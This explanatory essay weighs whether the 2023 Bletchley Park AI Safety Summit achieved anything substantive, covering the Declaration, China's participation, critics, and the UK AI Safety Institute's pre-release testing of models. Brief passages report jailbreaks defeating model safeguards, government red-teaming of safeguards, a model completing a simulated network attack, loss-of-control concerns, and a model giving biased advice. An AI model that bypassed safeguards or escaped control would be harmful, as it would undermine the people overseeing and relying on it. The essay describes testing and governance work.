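# Was the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit substantive or mainly symbolic diplomacy?

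## The summit and the Declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed

The AI Safety Summit of 2023 was the first global summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the meeting, and the British government held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the estate north of London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Its subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people, including ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society.

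According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), all the delegates met in a plenary on the first day and then split into eight roundtables. Four covered the risks of deliberate misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society as AI spreads through it. The other four discussed what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of selected governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met ministers from other countries.

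The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about testing new models before release, a UK AI Safety Institute, a commission for an international scientific report, and plans for further summits in South Korea and France.

Whether all this was substantive or symbolic depends on what would count as substance. Four questions help to separate the two, and they apply to every one of the outputs:

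1. Does the text say who must do what?
2. Can an outsider check compliance?
3. Did anyone act differently because of it?
4. Did it hold when keeping it was costly?

The Declaration's text is enough to judge whether it imposes duties and provides for checking them. Judging whether the signatories acted on it, and what they gave up to do so, requires the record of the following years. A declaration with weak terms can still matter, because ministers often act after a meeting in ways that no clause required. But a promise that requires nothing is easy to keep, so a kept promise only counts as evidence of substance if keeping it meant giving something up, for instance by delaying a profitable model.

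### What the Declaration asks of anyone

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has ten paragraphs. The first three cover the benefits of AI and its everyday risks, including those involving human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. The fourth turns to frontier AI. In a sentence that made the news, the governments see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They are especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

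Britain had worked for that wording. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The United States, China, 25 other governments and the EU agreed to a slightly softer version. That was a real diplomatic result, but the wording states a belief and leaves open what anyone will do about it.

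The Declaration states its commitments in weak terms. The governments "resolve" four times: to work together, to intensify their cooperation, to support a network of research on frontier safety, and to sustain a global dialogue. "As appropriate" appears three times and "where appropriate" twice. One of these qualifiers weakens what might have been a commitment to act, since the governments promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The governments say AI companies bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but only "encourage all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

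The Declaration also loosely defines frontier models, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard changes every few months, and the Declaration sets no threshold for computing power or measured ability. Two governments could disagree about whether the Declaration covers a given model, and the text would not settle the question.

The Declaration then sets out an agenda with a scientific part and a policy part. The scientific part is to identify the safety risks that countries share and build a common, evidence-based understanding of them. The policy part is to build "respective risk-based policies", which means each country writes its own, and approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It includes transparency from developers, metrics and tools for testing, and more expertise inside government.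 The text assigns none of these measures to a named body, sets no deadlines and includes no penalties for inaction. The only item with a date is in the last sentence, where the governments "look forward to meeting again in 2024".

The Declaration imposes almost no duties on its signatories, so there is almost nothing to check. The small exception is the planned 2024 meeting, which took place in Seoul that May. Neither the United States nor China had to give anything up to sign. The United States could still restrict chip exports to China, and China could still defend the open release of AI models.

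The official text of the Declaration ends with a list of "countries represented" and carries no signatures, although Sunak and most newspapers spoke of signing. The difference matters little because the document is non-binding either way. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, which suggests that governments saw some value in being on the list, but also shows how little joining required of them.

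Delegates discussed stricter measures than the Declaration adopted, according to the UK government's summary as chair. Multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One proposal was that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Another was that governments should test models early in training. Delegates also discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these ideas at later summits. Sunak conceded at his closing press conference that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), but he wanted to move quickly and without laws for now.

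One can defend the Declaration's weak wording as necessary to get so many signatories. Any binding clause would have needed the consent of the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU. There is a little evidence for this from the next day, when only ten countries and the EU backed a somewhat more specific statement on testing. But the hosts chose who attended that session, so nobody can tell how many of the other 18 countries would have refused.

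### China's seat

Inviting China caused Sunak trouble in his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation and wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" by it, as City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported. Her objection had some support in existing British policy, which, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) pointed out, described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and had already excluded Huawei from the country's 5G network. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

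It was unclear until the last moment whether China would attend. On 17 October, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. The next day, Xi Jinping launched his own Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chatham House read as a reference to the United States.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended and shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Much of his speech was conciliatory. He said China was willing to talk to all sides and help build a global framework, and he called for a system of testing and assessment, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American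 Security, a Washington think tank, took that line as a complaint about the US chip controls. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) quotes him as saying that people who think the two powers were coming together "really miss the forest for the trees".

China's role on the second day is less clear. It was absent from the official photograph and from Britain's list of "like-minded" participants, and journalists asked why it had been left out. China's science ministry then said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, as Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported. The programme had two meetings running side by side, so Wu was probably in Donelan's while Sunak's group dealt with testing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* is consistent with this, as it describes China as invited only to the ministerial meeting at both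 Bletchley and Seoul. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions.

China is missing from the list of governments in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and the Chinese ministry would not say why. The summit's headline achievement was getting China and the United States to sign the same document, but that document, the Declaration, requires nothing of its signatories. China was not part of the plan for safety testing, the only matter that affected what companies do with their models.

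By signing, China went on record that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and that countries should study the danger together. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought rivals could build on that sort of common ground. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed while their relations were poor. Drexel doubted that the precedent would carry over. He said American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate and space debris separate from the wider rivalry, but in their view China kept linking the two.

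Later events partly support each of them. The two governments discussed AI at bilateral summits in 2026, while their rivalry remained as sharp as ever. After one in September, Washington announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. This is cooperation on a narrow common interest, much as Trager expected, but it did not go through Britain or the series of summits that Bletchley began.

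### Washington's week

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report by Harris and Jaikaran (2024), counts more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on their safety tests. These duties applied above set levels of computing power, with a lower level for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to the CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The order was more specific than the Declaration about who must do what, and an outsider could check much of it. But Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

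On the afternoon of 1 November, while the summit was in session at Bletchley, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten the existence of humanity. But she also described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images and a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

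Harris was deliberately contesting what "safety" meant. A White House official's background note lists "Defining AI Safety" among her speech's three goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). The summit's agenda covered bias and election disruption in only one of its eight roundtables, and critics were already complaining loudly about that balance. Harris sided with them, though in milder terms than most of them used. She also differed from her host, Rishi Sunak, who had said the week before that there should be no rush to regulate. She called AI companies' voluntary promises "an initial step" and warned that without regulation some firms put profit ahead of safety.

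Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same speech, days after Sunak had promised the world's first. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that "the US definitely cut across the summit". Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from Bletchley to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the coverage.

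However, a British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its institute months earlier and that the two sides had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak publicly welcomed the announcement. The next day, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris (2023) praised his "great leadership" in bringing everyone together. Allies say such things whatever they think, so none of this proves goodwill, but the evidence for an ambush is thin. Whatever the motives, there is strong evidence that Washington had more to announce than its host.

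Cuéllar read the same events in the summit's favor. He credited it with spurring other governments to act and gave the executive order as his leading example. The official's remark about timing partly supports him, at least for the institute. Summits do create deadlines, but an order of that size takes months to draft, so the summit probably explains its date better than its contents. Being outshone also hurt British prestige more than it hurt AI safety. If the prospect of Bletchley hurried Washington even slightly, that counts in the summit's favor on the test of conduct.

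### What people made of it at the time

Sunak (2023) argued that the summit had succeeded in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity", and named four: a shared understanding of the risks, an expert panel to keep that understanding current, an agreement to test models before release, and a continuing series of summits. He also said that critics of his invitation to China had been wrong, both those who said he should not ask and those who said Beijing would never agree.

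The second half of that is fair, but he overstated other points in the speech. He said that "until this week" the world had no shared understanding of the risks, but it is doubtful that one week created one. The chair's summary records a range of views about which risks should come first. Three of his four achievements had also not happened yet. The panel still had to write its report, the companies had to hand over their models, and the later hosts had to keep safety on the agenda.

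The warmest outside assessment came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" and thought the relationships that ministers, executives and researchers formed there might matter as much as the commitments. He discloses that Carnegie staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit. He also makes a central factual error, saying that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, joined the commitment on testing before release. None of those four did. His remaining praise is for bringing people together, and it may well be deserved. A year later, a piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still called the decision to invite China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

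Michael Frank, in a debrief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, judged the summit "a substantive contribution" to global governance of AI because of its scope and membership. Earlier forums such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, either dealt mainly with other questions or drew on advanced economies. Bletchley focused on frontier models, and nine of the countries there, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three forums he compared it with.

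In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged the summit against what anyone could have expected a fortnight earlier. By that standard, he placed the results at "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He counted the testing agreement, the institute, the scientific report and the future summits as concrete, but classed the Declaration as "warm words". He also suspected that British influence over AI had already peaked.

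*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, gives the harshest reading of the Declaration, describing it as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and no advance on the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states had adopted in 2021. This is right about duties and mechanisms, but it gives too little weight to the sentence about catastrophic harm. Frank's point about the focus on frontier models is also a decent answer to the claim that nothing in the Declaration was new. The Lowy piece is more favorable about the testing statement, saying it "could have more substance" if the companies cooperated.

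John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the Declaration's value "may be largely symbolic" and that the work of turning values into regulation was still to be done. But he also called China's inclusion "perhaps the biggest achievement of the summit".

These commentators disagree less than their headlines suggest. Lowy and Tasioulas find the Declaration thin, and Gill, who thinks the gamble paid off, does not think highly of the text either. Cuéllar and Frank praise the act of convening the summit, as does Tasioulas when he discusses China. Hardly anyone outside government defended the text as a set of commitments. The remaining disagreement is about how much credit a government deserves for convening, which in November 2023 depended partly on predictions of what the guests would do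 next. Tasioulas's Oxford colleague Carissa Véliz said the event had been symbolic so far, but would have been a success if it led to an "adequate and binding international agreement".

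## Who was invited, and which risks were on the agenda

Critics said that the summit excluded the people AI affects, focused on the wrong risks, served the large AI companies and existed to make Rishi Sunak look good. They often combined these complaints. Three of the four appear in one sentence of an open letter sent to Sunak on 30 October 2023, whose signatories objected to "a closed door event" about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". But each complaint needs different evidence, and a summit with a poor guest list could still have changed how companies test their models.

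### The open letter and the guest list

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The signatories wanted the people most exposed to harm from AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers judged by their postcode and people living under biometric surveillance.

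Some signatories had advised the government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Ministers had quietly disbanded that board in September.

The UK government's attendee list of 31 October partly supports the letter. Besides the host, it includes 27 governments, seven international bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 organisations under "academia and civil society". At least 17 of those 46 are universities or parts of universities. The list has no trade unions, though it does include techUK, the trade body for British technology companies.

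The complaint about civil society as a whole is weaker. Six bodies on the list were known mainly for work on rights or present-day harms: the AI Now Institute and Mozilla (both signatories of the letter), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, and the African Commission on Human and People's Rights. About as many guests, including the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, were known for work on extreme risks. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant for digital technology, defended the selection to MPs on 8 November. He said the civil-society guests did not all care about one category of risk (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023), and the list supports that claim.

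A month earlier, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had said that numbers would be small because Bletchley Park is a small venue and he wanted a tightly focused meeting of around 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guests would be those "who have already done thinking in this area", according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That standard favours people who build or study frontier models over people affected by them. The small venue also does not explain why industry had 40 places and unions had none, and one seat for the TUC would not have made the meeting less focused.

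The organisers could also point to the AI Fringe, a separate week of events in London. The law firm Clifford Chance helped organise it with Google DeepMind, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The firm's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) describes sessions that went well beyond frontier models to democracy and bias. Eleven members of the public, called the People's Panel, spent four days there listening to sessions, questioning experts and trying AI tools.

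The AI Fringe's own account of the week lists the panel's seven recommendations, including a global AI governing body with citizens on it and something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could open when a system goes wrong. Panel members also wanted binding law. One asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" The panel finished its work on the Friday, the day after the summit closed, so it could not have influenced what the governments agreed. The Fringe gave more people a chance to speak, but not the say over the summit that the letter had asked for.

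### Bias, surveillance and work

Many AI ethics researchers and campaigners argued that talk of future catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. In an Amnesty International UK statement on the opening day, for example, Amnesty's Damini Satija criticised Sunak for praising the use of AI to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters" the week before without mentioning research showing that such systems discriminate.

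Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the best argument for this complaint in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He attended the first day and liked the summit. But he recalls that governments once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and meanwhile paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He fears that hype about extinction could misdirect governments' limited time and staff in the same way.

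The summit covered everyday social harms only briefly, in an early paragraph of the Declaration and one of eight roundtables. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired that roundtable. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), it found that known frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It was the only roundtable to call existing AI an existential threat, and the one on loss of control concluded that current models pose no existential risk.

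Schaake's group wanted governments to spell out how existing law on privacy, liability and intellectual property applies to AI. It wanted tests that measure AI's effects on society, and a wide range of citizens on government advisory boards. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government researchers had also demonstrated AI bias at the summit, showing a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested that they were working class.

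Whether frontier risk displaced these problems in government policy is a separate question. MPs at the same hearing found plenty of evidence that the government had neglected them. Britain's standard for public bodies to record the algorithms they use was voluntary and had produced only six reports since 2022. Mian said that existing regulators had the powers they needed, but could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes. The King's Speech the day before, which set out the government's legislative programme, had contained no AI bill.

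Much of this began before the summit, though. The government's white paper on AI, published in March 2023, left out the algorithm standard, and Sunak decided on the summit that summer. The summit took up a great deal of ministers' time, but there is little evidence that people facing bias or surveillance would have got more help without it.

Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI replied to the whole complaint in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*. He called short-term harms "a preview of the long-term risks", because in both cases an AI does something that people did not want. That argument fits the biased advice in the demonstration but not surveillance, where the AI may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

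### Open models and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the companies calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reported that on the Sunday before the summit he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying".

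LeCun argued that talk of catastrophe would frighten governments into strict rules on developing AI. He thought those rules would wipe out open models, which anyone can download and modify, and leave a few companies in the United States and China in control. He also thought the danger was remote. According to Gizmodo, he said that no AI system could yet learn even as well as a cat. LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which says that "openness is an antidote, not a poison". Its many other signatories included Schaake, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that releases open models.

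Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied seeking regulatory capture. He said that bias, misuse and loss of control all needed attention, and that governments should start before the worst dangers arrived. Neither man was neutral, since strict rules on open models would have hurt Meta and might well have helped Google. What governments then did is more useful to examine than either man's position.

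Delegates worried about open models. The summary of the roundtable on unpredictable advances points out that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, even if it turns out to be dangerous. The scientists' roundtable advised discussing the matter "but not too heatedly". Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI were also on the guest list and could argue for openness. Clifford told MPs afterwards that open models were among the big questions the summit had left unanswered.

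Clifford also rejected the charge of capture. In his view, the summit had scrutinized a few very large companies and placed no burden on small firms that build on their models. This is a fair answer as long as the scrutiny stays voluntary. If testing became a legal duty, Google could afford the cost far more easily than a young company like Mistral, and LeCun's worry would have some merit.

No such law followed from Bletchley, though LeCun may have been right about what some companies hoped for. The week after the summit, Mian told MPs that the government had no current plans to legislate on AI. Meta, DeepSeek and others have continued to release powerful open models.

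Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, made a different charge of capture. She took part on both days, and in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) she warned the assembled leaders and executives about "the dominance of a handful of private actors". She told a reporter that there was "a complete industry capture of this conversation", according to the AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Unlike LeCun, who wanted governments to leave research and development alone, Kak wanted them to confront the companies' power.

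Her version fits the facts better. The list included nearly as many companies as academic and civil society organisations combined, and the companies left with no new legal duties. But these facts don't prove that the companies caused this outcome. Sunak had said in a speech a week before the summit that Britain would always lean towards encouraging innovation, so he may already have agreed with them.

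### What Sunak stood to gain

Sunak had good reasons to want the summit to succeed. His party was far behind Labour in the polls and would lose power in July 2024. In the summer of 2023 he had said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*. This was an odd ambition for a government that had no plans to pass any AI regulation. Bletchley Park suited the ambition, and Sunak told delegates that there could be "nowhere more fitting", given its wartime history. Ministers later told UK Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

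On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage for about 40 minutes. Musk's AI company was one of nine that had just agreed to government testing of their models, so Sunak was interviewing a man whose products his officials were supposed to check. Martin calls the interview a "silly decision" and quotes a political correspondent who thought it "one of the maddest events I've ever covered".

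Sunak's motives don't settle whether the summit's results were real. A prime minister could set up the same testing institute out of vanity or fear, and its researchers would find the same flaws in a model either way. But self-interest is a reason to be suspicious of quick announcements, since a leader who wants credit will prefer them and has less reason to care whether anyone follows them up. The fairest test is therefore what survived after Sunak left office in July 2024. The Labour government kept the institute.

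### The people most worried about extinction

If the summit was as fixated on extinction as its critics said, the people most worried about it should have been delighted. Some were fairly pleased. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who had organised a well-known letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, was already "pretty hopeful" about the British process in September, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the Declaration as "an important step forward" in his *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023).

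Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was willing to call the summit a success, mostly because it had secured two more summits. In *On the UK Summit*, he also welcomed the testing institute and China's signature. But he was disappointed that the Declaration referred to "catastrophic" harm without mentioning extinction, and that Sunak, who had spoken about that risk before, left it out of his closing speech. Mowshowitz said he would not be surprised if, in five years, the meeting looked like either a turning point or nothing much.

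Others wanted development to stop. The campaign group PauseAI protested at Bletchley on the first day. It credited Britain with "acknowledging virtually every risk from AI", but PauseAI (2023) demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier research. It argued that controls must apply before training starts, because a dangerous capability is very hard to contain once it exists. Clifford had already called a pause premature. Inside the summit, participants in the roundtable on loss of control raised a possible pause in "some aspects of frontier AI development", but the idea went no further.

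Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, also wanted an indefinite halt, in his case to progress towards AI smarter than humans. He thought most of the British government's requests to companies were fine but nowhere near enough. He saw some value in testing models, for instance, but wanted governments to decide beforehand what they would do if a model failed and nobody knew how to fix it, which the Declaration doesn't address.

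## Testing models before release, and the institute set up to do it

On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before their release. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it "historic" and said companies should no longer "mark their own homework". If companies had really agreed to this, governments would have seen each new model early enough to ask for changes.

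The safety testing statement, which the UK government published the same day, is much weaker. In it, ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and agreed that rigorous assessment should happen before and after deployment. But no company committed to handing over a model. The statement sets no minimum time for testing and does not specify what should happen if a model fails. The governments "plan" to invest in testing and share results, and hope to develop common standards "in due course".

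Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", a phrase that became important later. Most frontier models come from American companies, so this wording gave the US government the main role in testing them. Britain could claim the same role for London-based Google DeepMind. The statement also says that governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, wherever the models come from. But Britain still had to rely mostly on goodwill if it hoped to test American models before release.

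The firmest task in the statement went to Britain. AISI was to build its testing process in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024, so the task at least had a named body and a rough deadline. There was some doubt about the rest, even among the participants. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the government's own press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

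### From taskforce to institute

Much of this had begun before the summit. In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In June, he said at London Tech Week that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. By then the government had put £100 million into what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts.

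Outside testing before release was therefore not a new idea in November, and the June promise was more specific about access than anything in the Bletchley text. The summit added more governments and a few more companies. It also turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, which proved more important than the statement. At the launch, the government announced partnerships with Singapore and with the US institute that Harris had just unveiled, and Sunak promised investment for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

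AISI grew quickly. Hogarth, its chair, wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science and technology department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI is now a directorate of the science and technology department, and Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But it has no legal power to make a company provide a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

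AISI published its first technical results that May. Its researchers had tested models already on the market for skills useful in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological harm, and for the ability to act autonomously. They also found that basic "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's rules, could defeat the built-in safeguards. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. None of this required early access, so AISI could do useful work even when companies didn't share their new models before release.

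The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after a summit in Paris. J.D. Vance, the US vice president, had told that summit he was not there "to talk about AI safety", as Fortune (2025) reported. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as a "logical next step" that would help the economy grow. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope, since the Bletchley statement had listed harm to society alongside national security, and AISI's researchers had demonstrated AI bias at the Bletchley summit. The institute continued to test for the most dangerous capabilities.

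Other governments copied the institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more within two years, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, and calls the British one the only well-resourced institute of the group. AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart in spring 2024 to work together on testing, and the institutes formed an international network that November. The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Governments had to hire people and spend money to set up these institutes, which is better evidence of influence than a signature. But most of the institutes are small, and the network can test only the models that companies give it.

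### Did the companies break a promise?

In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, pointed out in its newsletter that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without any British test beforehand. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should have to follow only American rules. Others in the industry worried about leaks of trade secrets and delays to their releases.

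The Center for AI Safety took this as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety commitments that hurt their business. Some readers of the newsletter questioned whether the companies had made a commitment at all. One, relying on quotations from Sunak and the government's press release, concluded that there had probably been some kind of verbal agreement. If so, the companies had broken the spirit of the agreement, but nobody could point to a written promise they had broken.

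This seems about right. The published statement contains no promise to share a model, so no company could break it by refusing. The companies' answers to Politico do suggest some understanding, because the companies explained why early testing was hard and did not deny having agreed to it. This evidence is weak, because a company seeking good relations with Britain had little to gain by contradicting its prime minister. Claude 3 is harder to reconcile with the promise of June 2023, but Sunak spoke then of "early or priority" access, which need not mean access to every model before its release.

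Much of the blame belongs to Sunak, who described a loose statement of intent as an agreement. AISI did the same on a smaller scale in its May 2024 report, where Hogarth referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and reported "real engagement" from the companies. He also reported that AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, which met the institute's own deadline. But Sunak's announcement had led people to expect far more than one model in six months.

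### How testing became routine

Access improved from the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave AISI its next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it that June. Late in the year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results. Two of the three companies that Politico had criticised were now sharing models with the British government, although no law had changed.

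The cooperation also deepened. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences. This is the best evidence that testing affected what a company did. The account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking cooperative, but the access it described went well beyond anything in the Bletchley statement.

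According to Politico, Google DeepMind was the only company that had shared a model early. But in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving AISI access. Sixty British parliamentarians complained about this in an open letter that August. Google gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, which came out in November.

By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems, which is a substantial record. However, AISI also tests models already on the market, so the figure does not measure how often companies gave it access before release.

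Outsiders can't easily find out more. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, declined to answer, writing that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it tested because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Narayan, 2026). Secrecy makes sense before a model's release, but it is harder to justify once the model is on sale, when a bare list of what AISI had tested would reveal little. Without such a list, voters and MPs can't tell which companies are cooperating.

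Still, testing before release had become normal for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by the end of 2025. This took longer than Sunak had suggested, and there were exceptions. Narayan's answer leaves the position of Meta and xAI unclear.

### Washington asks to go first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not release to the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that two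 years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

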